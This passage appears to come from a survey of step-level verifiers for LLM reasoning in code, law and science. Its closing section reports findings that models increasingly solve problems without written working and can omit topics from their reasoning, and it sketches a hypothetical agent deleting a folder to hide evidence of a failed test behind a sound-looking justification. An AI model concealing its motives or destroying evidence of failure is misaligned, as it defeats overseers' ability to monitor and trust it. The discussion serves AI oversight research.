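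Two of the paper's headline figures need caution. Hu and colleagues say the manual review found that about 60% of right verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the review's detailed results don't contain that figure. The closest result is that 61% of the outside facts cited by Claude Sonnet 5 were wrong. The paper also says that holistic judges miss 87% of reasoning errors. This is the percentage of errors reported by VERA that the judges didn't report, and nobody confirmed that all of VERA's reports were correct.

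Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, let the model explain itself in prose and formalized the explanation afterwards. An agent reads the code and answers a question about it. A language model then turns the agent's explanation into simple logical facts, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 12" or "its value reaches line 40". Finally, a logic program tests whether these facts are enough to establish the answer. The full argument has two parts:

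code ⇒ the agent's claims ⇒ the answer.

The method checks only the second arrow. If the agent wrongly claims that a value reaches line 40, the answer can still pass. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the first arrow to future work and suggest that existing program-analysis tools could do it.

They first tested the method on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed only 18 of these when the model extracted the facts once, and 36 when it extracted them five times and pooled the results. The checker confirmed at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs, and it confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations. Most of the failures came from the translation, because the model left out facts that were in the explanation. Translation is also a frequent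 source of failures when models convert mathematics into Lean.

In the second test, the agent had to decide whether the two pieces of code in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. It got eight wrong, and the checker caught six of these errors. In one of those six, the agent had assumed that two functions called "has_value" and "IsEmpty" must be opposites. The checker treats functions with different names as different unless it has evidence otherwise, so it rejected the assumption.

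The same caution made it reject three correct answers, including one about a harmless rewrite of a "switch" statement as a series of "if" statements. Overall, it confirmed only 3 of the 8 equivalent pairs and rejected all 12 non-equivalent ones. Its confirmations were reliable in this small test, but a rejection was weak evidence that two programs differed.

### Legal judgments

Suppose a tenant hands back the keys three months before the lease ends, and the landlord sues for the remaining rent. The result may depend on whether taking the keys counted as agreeing to end the lease. The law has a test for this, but applying it takes judgement, and two competent judges may disagree. A step in a legal argument can therefore be well argued even if the court did not adopt it.

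Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, trained a system to predict whether Hong Kong courts had upheld a claim. It identifies the points in dispute, reasons about them step by step, and uses a verifier to find steps that need correcting. To train the verifier, they gave each step three scores:

| Score | What it measures | Validity or usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Whether the step fits the facts and follows proper legal logic | Validity |
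| Progressiveness | Whether it moves the argument towards a judgment | Usefulness |
| Potential | The share of sampled continuations that reach the court's actual decision | Usefulness |

The step's overall score is the lowest of the three, and a step that scores below 0.5 counts as an error. Shi and colleagues chose the minimum because an average can hide a serious fault. A step that misreads a statute but favours the side that won might score 0.2 for correctness, 0.9 for progressiveness and 1.0 for potential. The average of 0.7 would pass, but under the minimum rule the step scores 0.2 and counts as an error.

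Taking the minimum can also teach the verifier to reject a sound step because it favours the losing side. Such a step might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that a step is invalid, that it doesn't help, or that the court decided the other way. Even the correctness score depends partly on the outcome. GPT-4 assigned it by comparing the step with the court's own reasoning and judgment, so a well-argued dissent could easily score badly.

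LegalReasoner agreed with the court in 80.3% of the Hong Kong cases, compared with 74.5% without verification and correction. With an ordinary LLM judge in place of the trained verifier, agreement was 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the gain. Much of the benefit also seems to come from the corrections, for which the system can look up statutes and precedents, compare a step with the facts, or recalculate compensation with a short program. When a verifier trained on the same legal data only picked the best of ten answers, without correcting any, agreement was 76.8%.

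All of these figures may be somewhat too high. GPT-4 expanded the descriptions of the facts using the court's reasoning and judgment, so that they contained enough information to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then looked for hints that gave away the result, but some may have remained.

Shi and colleagues also compared the verifier with human labels on 160 steps, and it agreed with 85.7% of them. Agreement fell to 80.6% when they left out the correctness score and to 78.3% when they left out potential. Those two results differ by only about four steps, so they don't show that potential matters more. But the drop without potential suggests that the human labels also reflected more than validity.

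### Scientific explanations

Theoria rewrites an argument as a series of states and checks every change between them. Saldivar and Slivinski ran it on 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| Declined | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| All | 59 | 6 | 65 |

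Of the 34 answers Theoria certified, 97% were right, compared with 91% of all the solver's answers. This is weak evidence that the checking helped, because there were so few wrong answers. A random selection of 34 answers would have included at most one wrong answer about 8% of the time.

The drawback is clearer, since Theoria declined to certify 26 of the 59 right answers, or 44%. It certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to scientific reasoning being hard to put into their format, especially the long chains of reactions in organic synthesis. That is plausible, though overly strict judges could produce the same pattern.

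Much scientific reasoning is *inference to the best explanation*, also called abduction. A scientist considers possible explanations for an observation and accepts the one that fits best. Suppose a chemist has a compound with the formula C₃H₆O, and a test shows that it contains a carbonyl group, a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom. Acetone fits both observations, but so does propanal, so the fit doesn't prove that the compound is acetone.

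Theoria accepts only a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem as a reason, and none of these justifies going from "acetone fits" to "it is acetone". In this case, the chemist can repair the argument by eliminating the alternative. Acetone and propanal are the only two compounds with that formula and a carbonyl group, and propanal produces a silver mirror with a standard reagent while acetone doesn't. If no mirror appears, the compound must be acetone. Theoria can check this elimination as a series of citations and computations.

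This works because the list of candidates is complete. A multiple-choice question also gives a complete list, so a solver can sometimes rule out every option but one. Researchers usually can't list every possible explanation, so the best one on their list may be wrong because the right one is missing. This resembles a proof that omits a case, except that in research no one can show that the listed cases cover everything.

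New evidence can also overturn the conclusion without exposing a mistake in any earlier step. Adding premises can't make a valid proof invalid, but an inference from a patient's symptoms to influenza may be reasonable only until a test comes back positive for something else. A step-level verifier that is given only the premises available before the test can judge whether influenza was the best explanation then, but not whether the patient had it.

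Saldivar and Slivinski suggest adding measurement, statistical inference and model assumption as new kinds of reason for experimental science. These would help a judge know what to look for, such as whether a sample was large enough or an instrument was accurate, but would not provide a rule for deciding when one explanation is sufficiently better than another. A more modest verdict, such as that the evidence favours influenza over the three other illnesses considered, may be easier to check. The reader would then know which rival explanations the argument had ruled out, and could add others.

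### Arguments offered as a record of the model's thinking

In all these cases, the verifier checks whether an argument supports its conclusion. People also read a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer or why it took an action. A valid argument doesn't show either, because a model can reach a conclusion one way and justify it another.

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.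 The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

These tests show what models can do, but not how often their written reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. Still, a model that can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing it down could reach many of its answers first and write the arguments for them afterwards.

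This matters little for a proof, which is valid or invalid however its author found it. The verifier needs only the text and the sources it cites. Similarly, a programmer can check an explanation of a bug by comparing it with the code. In VERA's results, a flawed record is a bad explanation of the code, but it doesn't prove that the model found the bug by flawed reasoning, because the model may have found it another way and then filled in the record badly.

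An explanation of conduct is different because its subject is the process itself. Suppose an AI agent has to free some disk space and deletes a folder. Asked why, it gives this argument:

1. The rules allow the deletion of temporary files more than 30 days old.
2. The folder contained only temporary files, all at least 40 days old.
3. So the rules allowed the deletion.

A step-level verifier can compare the first two steps with the rules and the file records, and the third step follows from the first two. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the deletion was allowed. Suppose the folder also held the only evidence that the agent had failed an earlier test, and the agent deleted it for that reason. The argument would still be sound. Checking its steps more closely could not reveal the motive, because the argument contains no claim about why the agent deleted the folder.

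If the agent added "I deleted the folder because it was old", the verifier would have a claim about the cause but usually no premises to check it against. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes oversight as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, explains that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. If the written reasoning becomes less informative, oversight will have to rely more on other evidence.

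In the example, investigators could rerun the agent many times with the same folder but without the evidence of the failed test. If it consistently left the folder alone, its stated reason would be hard to believe, even if its argument were valid.
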